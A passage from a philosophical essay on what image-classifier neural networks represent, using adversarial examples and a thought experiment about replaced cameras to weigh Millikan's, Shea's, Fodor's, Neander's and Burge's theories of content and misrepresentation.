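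This content concerns people's judgements, so it is not proximal, but it isn't about the animal either. The label and the animal rarely differ in training, because most labels are correct. Where they do differ, the training history supports the interpretation that the network represents the label. Shea's theory also lets designers give a system its function, and the people who build classifiers generally want to find dogs, so their intentions support the interpretation that it represents the animal.

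In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin uses adversarial examples to argue against Egan's view that a computing system really represents only mathematical objects, such as the numbers it calculates with, and that talk of edges or dogs is an optional gloss. Facchin replies that one altered picture often fools several networks in the same way, although their weights differ. The networks then make the same error with different mathematical contents, so those contents can't explain the error. He adds that researchers' actual explanations refer to things in the world.

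Facchin infers too quickly from the transfer of attacks between networks that the networks represent distal content. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between their toy networks when the inputs were correlated, although those inputs were only numbers and did not come from any scene. Shared statistics in the data can therefore produce shared errors without any distal content. Transfer is also less general than Facchin's argument assumes, as Li and colleagues found when they compared networks trained by different methods. Facchin's point about the word "misclassification" is stronger, because calling a label wrong requires some standard outside the calculation, such as the cat in the photograph.

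### Is a network that calls an altered cat a dog mistaken?

Suppose an adversary changes a picture of a cat so that the unit becomes active and the network's label changes to "dog". The label seems clearly false of the scene. Millikan's and Shea's theories both support this judgment, because during training the "dog" label succeeded when the picture showed a dog.

Fodor's problem arises again here, because if the label "dog" means "dog or altered picture", it is true of an altered picture of a cat. A standard network's training set contains no altered pictures, so "dog" and "dog or altered picture" fit its history equally well. Shea replies that conditions joined by an arbitrary "or" are poor candidates for causal explanation. Dogs in the pictures explain why the label "dog" lowered the loss, and mentioning altered pictures adds nothing to that explanation. The answer is simpler for a robust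 network, because adversarial training includes altered cats and raises the loss when the network labels them "dog". This selects directly against the disjunctive content.

Another view is that the network represents the pattern correctly, because the adversary did add a pattern that predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs. This is plausible for the unit if it represents the pixel pattern, and its representation can then be accurate even though the label is wrong. If the unit represents fine fur, its representation is also inaccurate, because the cat's coat has not changed.

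A network's label is not correct just because the network is "correct about the pattern". The network's output is a function of the pixels, so for every output there is some condition that the pixels meet exactly when the network gives that output. If the output meant only that the pixels met that condition, the network could never be wrong, even if it labelled an unaltered photograph of a dog "cat".

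If a network labels an altered picture of a cat "dog" and the picture still looks like a cat, the label is mistaken whether it means "the animal is a dog" or "people would label this picture a dog." Egan's and Hacohen's arguments suggest a third verdict, that the label has no determinate content and so is neither true nor false. But indeterminacy between these two meanings would matter only if one were true and the other false, and here both are false.

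The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on fixed targets is a harder case. With CIFAR-10's categories in their usual order, the fixed rule labeled altered pictures of deer as "dog", so during training the network's "dog" output counted as correct when the picture showed a deer with an added dog-like pattern. When the network later labels an ordinary dog "dog", its training history gives little reason to call the answer correct. The researchers count it as correct because they compare it with the original labels. The third verdict is more plausible here, since the network's history and its users' purposes support different contents.

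Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks never learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. Buckner gives the example of a cloud, which can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can make both judgements, but a classifier has only one score for each category. If the score for "dog" means "looks like a dog", a network that labels such a cloud "dog" may be right.

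The distinction is useful for clouds, plush toys and the orange curve that a network labelled "volcano", where a person can see some resemblance and no correct category is available. It is less useful for the altered cat. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people found altered pictures very slightly more like the target category, but an altered cat still looks far more like a cat than a dog, so the label is wrong in both senses.

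Knowing what the unit represents would also change what an adversarial example can explain. Browne and Swift point out that the same calculation, which finds a small change to the input that changes the answer, produces both adversarial examples and a common kind of explanation, such as "You were denied a loan because your income was £30,000; with £45,000 you would have got it". They argue that the loan explanation makes sense because "income" means something, while individual pixels mean very little. If researchers established that the unit responds to one camera brand's sharpening, the altered image would show that the network would have classified this cat as a dog if the picture had come from that brand of camera. This would explain the error and be a good reason not to use the network.

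### Every camera replaced overnight

If someone replaced every camera in the world overnight with a new model that processes images differently, the dogs, the cats, the photographers and the network's weights would stay the same. The new cameras would still resolve fine fur and grass, but they wouldn't produce the old brand's halo.

If the unit responds to fur or grass, it works about as well in the morning as it did the day before, but if it responds to the halo, it stops responding. A network that answered "dog" only when it detected the halo now answers "cat" every time and is right only half the time.

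If current correlations alone determine what the output represents, it no longer represents dogs, because it stopped correlating with them overnight. The network's answers in the morning then aren't mistakes about dogs, which is odd, since people would complain about exactly those answers. Dretske, Millikan and Shea avoid this result by holding that the past fixes content. On their theories, the output still represents dogs and cats, and half its answers are false. Shea says explicitly that a state can misrepresent even when every component works as designed, if the environment differs from the one in which the system learned.

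On Neander's theory, the error arises only in the output, because the halo unit was selected to respond to halos and is correctly inactive when there are none. On Burge's theory, a network's failure to detect dogs when the camera changes shows that it never had constancy across cameras.

The network's errors with the new cameras don't show that it never represented dogs. A person who puts on the prism glasses is in roughly the same position. She makes systematic errors because the equipment between her and the world has changed, and few people would infer that she had never seen where anything was. But unlike the network, which receives only the pictures, she can touch the things she reaches for and correct her mistakes. Before she put on the glasses, her visual states also depended on where things were, whereas the halo never depended on the dogs.

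Suppose the manufacturers bring the halo back in a model that people mostly use to photograph cats, and engineers retrain the network on the new pictures. The unit still responds to the same arrangement of pixels, but its activity now raises the score for "cat". On the simple application of Millikan's theory, its content has changed from "dog" to "cat". On Neander's theory, its content is still the halo. Theories that fix content by history also need an account of when the change happened. The old history still dominates after one batch of new pictures but hardly matters after a million, and in between the unit's content is probably indeterminate.
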